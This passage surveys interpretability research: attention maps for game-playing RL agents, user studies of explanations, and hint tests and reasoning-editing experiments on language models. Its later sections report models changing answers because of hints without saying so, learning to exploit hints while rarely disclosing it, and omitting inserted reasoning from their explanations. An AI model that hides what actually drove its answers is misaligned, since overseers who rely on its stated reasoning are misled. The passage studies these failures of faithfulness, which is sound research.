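Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed this advice and paired their maps with tests of behaviour. Their agents are ordinary networks without a built-in attention module. "Attention" here means how much each part of the input mattered to an agent, as measured by a post hoc attribution method. The method divides the network's output among the units that contributed to it, working back layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Beylier and colleagues then add up the shares for each object, such as the ball or the bricks,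 and repeat this on the same frames throughout training.

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout. Early in training, all the agents shifted their focus from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved much. Later, the bricks' share of that focus rose to about 60% for the two algorithms based on Q-learning but stayed near 20% for the two policy gradient methods. One algorithm from each group could reach a score of about 400, so the scores alone did not reveal this difference.

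When the researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-learning agents lost nearly all their score and the others were unaffected. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which no agent attended to much, had no measurable effect on any agent. The maps had correctly shown which agents each change would hurt. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a recording, although it covers only one game.

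A second experiment used three versions of Pong introduced in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024). One adds a second ball that brings no reward, and another rewards the agent for hitting the second ball. After training, the researchers sent both balls toward the agent at the same moment, too far apart for it to reach both. Across 100 such trials per agent, the agents mostly went for the ball that received the larger share of their attention, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents that had trained with the unrewarded ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it, a fault that would be hard to see in their scores.

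The third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four buttons to match a colour on a display, and the agent relied more on signals from its joints than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved, and these agents paid more attention to the buttons. This is consistent with memorisation, but a direct test would have been to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones.

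The method needs a list of objects in advance, so it can miss relations such as distance or speed. In Pong, it could show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent compares the heights of the two paddles.

### Can people use the explanation?

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three cart-pole policies: a hardened decision tree, a hardened rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants had to work out what the agent would do in five states, then rate how understandable and usable the policy was. The researchers also timed them.

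Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The network was simplified, with weights rounded to make the sums easy to do by hand. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The comparison therefore probably understates the tree's advantage.

However, Silva and colleagues report the ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct. Cart-pole also has only four input variables, and the tree was small. Kohler and colleagues note that earlier user studies support the common belief that trees are easier to interpret than networks, but they also cite Lipton's argument that a deep tree may be harder to read than a compact network.

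Studies of maps have had weaker results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent that plays a simple strategy game. Some saw a map of important areas, some saw bars showing which types of reward the agent expects, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

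For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people single moments from the game, each with an explanation, and asked them to choose the goal they thought the agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

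| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Map of the areas that influence the next action | 22.5% |

The forecast mainly helped people identify one goal, losing a life. Only that agent's forecast contained negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. With the map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal may differ from those that matter to the network.

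All four explanations were post hoc, but people would see a built-in attention map in the same form and could misread it in the same way. The most useful explanation showed the agent playing but revealed nothing about how it decides.

Participants' ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanations described the next action, more confident participants were right less often. These results weaken the evidence from the ratings in Silva and colleagues' study, but not from the completion times. They also suggest that a readable agent can make people confident in a wrong idea of what it is doing.

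### Do models mention what changed their answer?

Written reasons look easier to check than maps, because a reader can see whether a sentence mentions a particular influence. Several studies of language models use this in a *hint test*. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to another option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version, in which the question begins with the remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and an honest account of the reasoning should mention it:

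$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If a model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, its disclosure rate is 40%, because the rate includes only the questions where it switched.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 questions and six types of hint, including someone's opinion, a visual pattern and metadata. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5%, the lowest of the six types, for hints that appealed to consistency.

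The design comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Young reports that they found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure only modestly before levelling off. When the training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so the models had no incentive to describe how they had found it.

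The exact rates depend on who or what judges the text. Young had three automatic classifiers label the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

It also matters whether people read the reasoning or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words referring to a hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. Someone who sees only the final answer would therefore miss most of what the reasoning reveals.

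The disclosure rate is a crude measure, however. It shows only whether the text leaves out one known influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The text can omit the hint and still contain steps the model used, so a low rate does not show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, and experimenters have to change the text to find out whether it does.

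### Changing the words

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment on 396 pairs of decisions in which the agent had chosen different actions. Researchers combined the situation from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from the other. The action that went with the inserted reasoning then had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the original action, so the reasoning clearly influenced the decision. In a second experiment, smaller edits to the text had less effect when the agent already strongly preferred an action.

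Text in a model's reasoning can drive its output without appearing in the model's later explanation. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which reliably changed the outputs. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the models rarely included the inserted reasoning, and almost never did when it was blatantly inappropriate. Here the reasoning is an intrinsic explanation, and the model's later account is an unfaithful post hoc one.

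Training can weaken the link between an agent's written reasons and its actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested an agent on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a simulated household. The experimenters inserted a plausible but false reason for the wrong action. Before the paper's proposed training, the agent followed the false reason 81.75% of the time. After training, it did so 28.25% of the time and still chose correctly in 50.75% of cases. Removing the written reason lowered the trained agent's accuracy only from 86.50% to 80.75%.

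The trained agent performs better because a bad sentence is less likely to mislead it. But this also makes its written reasons a less reliable guide to its actions. Good performance can therefore conflict with strong dependence on the readable part, at least when that part may contain errors.

The link between stated reasons and actions seems weakest in DeepThinkVLA, a robot controller that writes its reasoning before it moves. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested this link by reversing the stated choice, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and leaving the rest of the text alone. On average, this changed how far the gripper approached the object by only 0.1 mm. The gripper's command differed in 18.8% of the short action sequences, but replacing the text with gibberish had a larger effect on both measures. The robot seems to react more to disruption of the text than to its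 meaning. A high success rate for this robot is therefore poor evidence that an agent can act on readable reasons without losing performance.
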